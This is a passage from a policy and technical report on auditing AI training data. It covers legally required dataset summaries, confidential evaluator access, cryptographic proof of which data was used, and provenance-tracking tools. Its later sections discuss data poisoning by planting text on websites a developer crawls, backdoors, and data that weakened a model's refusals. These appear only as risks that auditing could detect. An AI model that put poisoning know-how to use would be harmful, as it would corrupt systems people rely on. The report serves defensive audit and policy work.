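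By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but lacked it. The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. The Swiss model Apertus got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got a C+ and a C. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which share a summary, got a C and a D+. The lab cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

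Some of the omissions would hinder an auditor. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most providers named datasets such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version. No provider listed the websites it had crawled, though the template requires this. xAI mentioned no measures to remove child abuse material in its summary for Grok.

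The Californian disclosures are even vaguer. Shen and colleagues describe OpenAI's as a short document that mentions public data, data from partners, data from users and trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services. Anthropic's was the most detailed of the three, but Shen and colleagues judge that none of them gives enough information to change how anyone trains a model.

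xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and the company appealed, as CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* sets out. In July 2026, California told the appeals court that the law requires only factual information that helps consumers choose a product, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). xAI was still pursuing the appeal in late October.

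### Whether an auditor could trace anything from a summary

An auditor could not run any of the tracing methods on these disclosures, because the methods all require the training text itself, which even a perfect EU summary would not include.

At most, an auditor could approximate the training data. If a developer named the version of Common Crawl it used, the auditor could search the same archive for hazardous papers. But the developer will have filtered the archive, and the template does not require details of every filter. It covers the removal of illegal content, but most biology papers that worry safety researchers are legal. An auditor who found such a paper in the archive still wouldn't know whether the model had trained on it.

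Shen and colleagues sort data disclosure into levels, from written descriptions to full access. The table applies their levels to the methods in this field.

| What the developer provides | What an auditor could do with it | Required by either law? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Check whether the developer reports using a named dataset | Yes |
| Yes-or-no answers about particular documents | Check for known hazardous papers or leaked test questions | No |
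| Random sample | Estimate how common a kind of text is and, with the model's weights, map its broad influence | No |
| All the data | Search for any text and, with weights, code and enough computing power, estimate influence or retrain | No |

A useful compromise would be for the developer to keep the corpus secret but answer yes or no when asked whether it contains a particular document. However, it is difficult to decide what counts as a match. Shen and colleagues cite research in which models reproduced a text by assembling it from fragments, although none of its word sequences were in the training data. A developer could therefore train on a reworded paper and truthfully answer that the original was not in the corpus.

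### The case for summaries, and Orr's criticism

Summaries still have some value for safety. If every image company had named its large public datasets in 2023, Stanford could have identified which generators had trained on LAION-5B. The requirement to name the models behind synthetic data is also useful because a model can pick up traits from another model's answers. An auditor who knows which model wrote those answers can test that model for the same behaviour.

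Blankvoort and colleagues, in their March article, argue that summaries let copyright holders, privacy regulators and researchers check on companies that otherwise reveal very little. They call the EU requirement the best chance so far of seeing what goes into the leading models. They also point out that small open-source teams managed to comply, so large companies can hardly claim that complying is too burdensome. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) defends the Californian law before the appeals court with a similar argument.

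In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) doubts that more detail would help much. Orr says a list of a dataset's contents reveals little about why the developer included them or how anyone could contest that decision. For example, outsiders don't know how companies' web crawlers decide which pages to collect first. Orr also argues that written accounts of datasets make a messy process look orderly in hindsight, so readers can't see that the developer could have chosen differently.

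This is a fair criticism of filters. For instance, an auditor who saw only the documents that passed the *Deep Ignorance* filter could not have worked out that the team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. But Orr is mainly concerned with accountability for bias and rights. An auditor tracing a capability needs the data's contents far more than the reasons for including them, and current summaries provide neither.

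### Confidential access

A developer could instead let outsiders examine its training data in confidence. Shen and colleagues cite a US court ruling that let data owners inspect a developer's training data for unauthorised use of their work.

AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of the non-profit METR access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, each with an agreed scope, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It is not clear that either arrangement includes access to training data. Without that data, an evaluator could test the models thoroughly but not trace a capability to its source.

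If an agreement did include the data, an evaluator could use the developer's own machines to search it and estimate its influence on the model, without copying anything. Retraining a leading model would be harder, because only the developer has the computing power, and the evaluator would have to persuade the company to pay for it. A smaller model trained on the same data might be a workable substitute.

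Confidential findings are also harder to check than open ones. A reader could repeat Rosser and Lee's bold-type test and dispute the result, but nobody outside the agreement could do the same for a closed model.

### Proving which data a developer used

An evaluator also has to trust that the corpus on the developer's machine is the one the model trained on. The evaluator can look for evidence that the model was trained on a given document, for instance by checking whether it predicts the text better than similar text from outside the corpus. Showing that the developer left nothing out is much harder, because the evaluator doesn't know which omitted documents to test for.

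Shen and colleagues suggest some cryptographic approaches. Before training, a developer could publish a hash of its dataset, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The developer could not then substitute a cleaner dataset without detection. To show that the model trained on this data and nothing else, the developer would also need to prove that every training step used only the hashed data, or run the training on secure hardware that certifies which program and data it loaded. Shen and colleagues present these as research directions, not finished tools.

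With a fully open model, an auditor could check the developer's account by repeating part of the training. The auditor would start from one checkpoint, train on the stated data in the stated order, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

If a training run cost $2.75 million, like that of the largest Olmo 3 model, and left 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, repeating the training between one checkpoint and the next would cost about $2,750. If the developer had secretly used other data in 5 percent of these intervals, an auditor who repeated 60 at random, for about $165,000, would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The repeated training would never match the developer's checkpoints exactly, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines. Comparing them might therefore expose a hidden dataset but miss a few hundred planted documents.

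### Recording sources during training

Tracing would be easier if developers kept better records from the start. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to label each answer with the dataset it came from. They train it on each example in two forms, once as an ordinary question and answer and once with a special marker before the question and a dataset label after the answer. A developer who later puts the marker before a prompt gets a label along with the response.

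The researchers tested this on two 8-billion-parameter models and five datasets, including WMDP. The labels were right about 96 percent of the time on average, compared with 98 to 99 percent for a separate one-billion-parameter classifier. The WMDP labels were all correct, but this is weak evidence because WMDP was the only multiple-choice dataset and simpler text comparisons also scored 100 percent. There was stronger evidence when the researchers turned two of the other datasets into multiple-choice questions, because the labels remained accurate while the accuracy of the comparison methods fell sharply.

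The main problem for an auditor is that the labels cover only the later training. Both models could already have learned a lot of biology in pretraining. A label that attributes a correct answer to WMDP may therefore identify the dataset that the question resembles, even though the model learned the answer elsewhere. Mo and colleagues did not remove a labelled dataset and retrain to see whether the answers changed.

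The labels may be more useful for containing a problem than for explaining it. The team also trained the models to refuse questions related to any dataset the developer names. The models refused nearly all such questions and very few others, so a developer who discovered a bad dataset could limit the damage without retraining.

*OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) records who wrote each piece of training text. Developers usually lose this information when they clean the text and pack it into large files. OriginBlame stores a hash of every record along with its source and authors, and can track individual stretches of tokens. Xue designed it for people who ask a developer to remove their work. On 219,555 Wikipedia pages, it cut the text a developer would have to delete from 101 times the necessary amount to 1.3 times. It slowed one data-processing program by 1.3 to 4 percent and another by 2.1 to 19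 percent.

The same records could help after a poisoning attack. If investigators learned that one account had posted the planted documents, they could list every record from that account instead of searching a billion documents. But OriginBlame can't identify the account or show whether that account's text affected the model. It also can't reconstruct sources that developers never recorded, so it won't help with existing models that lack those records.

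### Whether openness helps attackers

Matlin and colleagues warn that a map from abilities to their sources could be used to guide poisoning or concentrate harmful skills, which is a reasonable objection to publishing all of this. An open corpus also gives attackers a clean, searchable copy of any hazardous text it contains.

The objection is weaker for a corpus than for a ranked list of the documents that best teach a model about biological weapons. Most of an open corpus comes from public web pages, so an attacker could collect the same text independently, though with more effort. The ranked list would be much more dangerous because it would save the attacker much of the work of assembling good training material. This is a good reason to publish the corpus and the method but restrict the list, as *Deep Ignorance* did with its deleted documents. Matlin and Chakraborty's team could release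 document scores because it was tracing harmless abilities.

Poisoning is a more difficult case because an attacker who knows which websites a developer uses can plant text there, and both an open corpus and a detailed EU summary would reveal those websites. But openness can also protect a dataset. In 2023, LAION computed hashes for the images behind its links after researchers warned that an attacker could replace them. Anyone who downloads an image can compare it with its hash and discard it if it has changed. LAION later used the same hashes to find the abuse images.

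LAION's reissue also shows how to publish a correction safely. Anyone with an old copy of the dataset can compare it with the new one and delete the links that were removed. Those include tens of millions of links besides the illegal ones, so the comparison does not reveal which are illegal.

Outside scrutiny has uncovered faults in open datasets. LAION had filtered its dataset before release and still missed the images that Thiel found, and Ai2's published data let Goodfire find the pairs that weakened OLMo's refusals. A closed dataset may contain the same faults with no outsider to notice them. PetaPixel reported that Thiel nonetheless thought LAION-5B should not have been released without much more rigorous checks. His argument for checking a corpus before release also applies to closed datasets, since models trained on them reach the public too.

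Auditors also need a safe way to report what they find. LAION complained that it heard about the abuse images from a journalist a day before the report came out, though Stanford had known for weeks or months. Giving the developer time to act before publication would matter even more for a hazardous document or a working backdoor.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

Regulators, companies and courts would use this evidence for different purposes, and some of them need far less than proof of cause.

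| Use | Evidence that would be enough | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a filter | Expert labels on random samples | Samples of what the filter kept and what it removed |
| Investigating an incident | Influence rankings or text matches as leads, then a removal test | Data and checkpoints for the suspected stage |
| Deciding whether to release a model | Tests of the finished model, including after fine-tuning | The model's weights |
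| Liability for using particular material | Proof that the material was in the training data | A verified copy of the data |
| Liability for harm from a model's output | Repeated removal tests on the material in question | All of the data and the means to retrain |

Checking a filter is the most practical use of data access. If 1 percent of a corpus concerns biological threats, a random sample of 10,000 documents should contain about 100 of them, enough for a decent estimate. After a filter that removes 98 percent of those documents, the same size sample would contain only about two, so an auditor would need around half a million documents to find another 100. A classifier could pick out the likely ones for experts to read. The result would show whether the filter did what the developer said, but not whether the model lacks the knowledge.

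An incident investigator can start with weaker evidence, because a false lead wastes only time. Goodfire's work on refusals is a good model because it used retraining to confirm the results of a quick ranking. An investigator who stopped at the ranking might recommend deleting harmless data. If the removal test fails, the investigator should report the stage of training and say that the source is undetermined.

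A release decision should rest more on tests of the model than on evidence about its training data, because a clean corpus does not guarantee a safe model. Data evidence is most useful for judging whether a safeguard will last, since an attacker will probably find it harder to restore filtered knowledge than to get around a refusal.

Liability requires the strongest evidence, and the standard depends on the claim. In a dispute over illegal images or unlicensed books, proof that the developer used them may be enough. Shen and colleagues point out that the risk of such lawsuits gives developers a reason to disclose as little as possible.

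A claim that a particular document caused a model to help with an attack would be much harder to prove. If two manuals teach the same technique, each publisher could argue that removing its manual would have made little difference. A court would also need to know that the expert had chosen the attribution method in advance. With present methods, an expert could sometimes show that a large group of documents contributed to an ability and that the developer chose to include them. That evidence might support a claim against the developer, but it would hardly support one against the author of a single paper.
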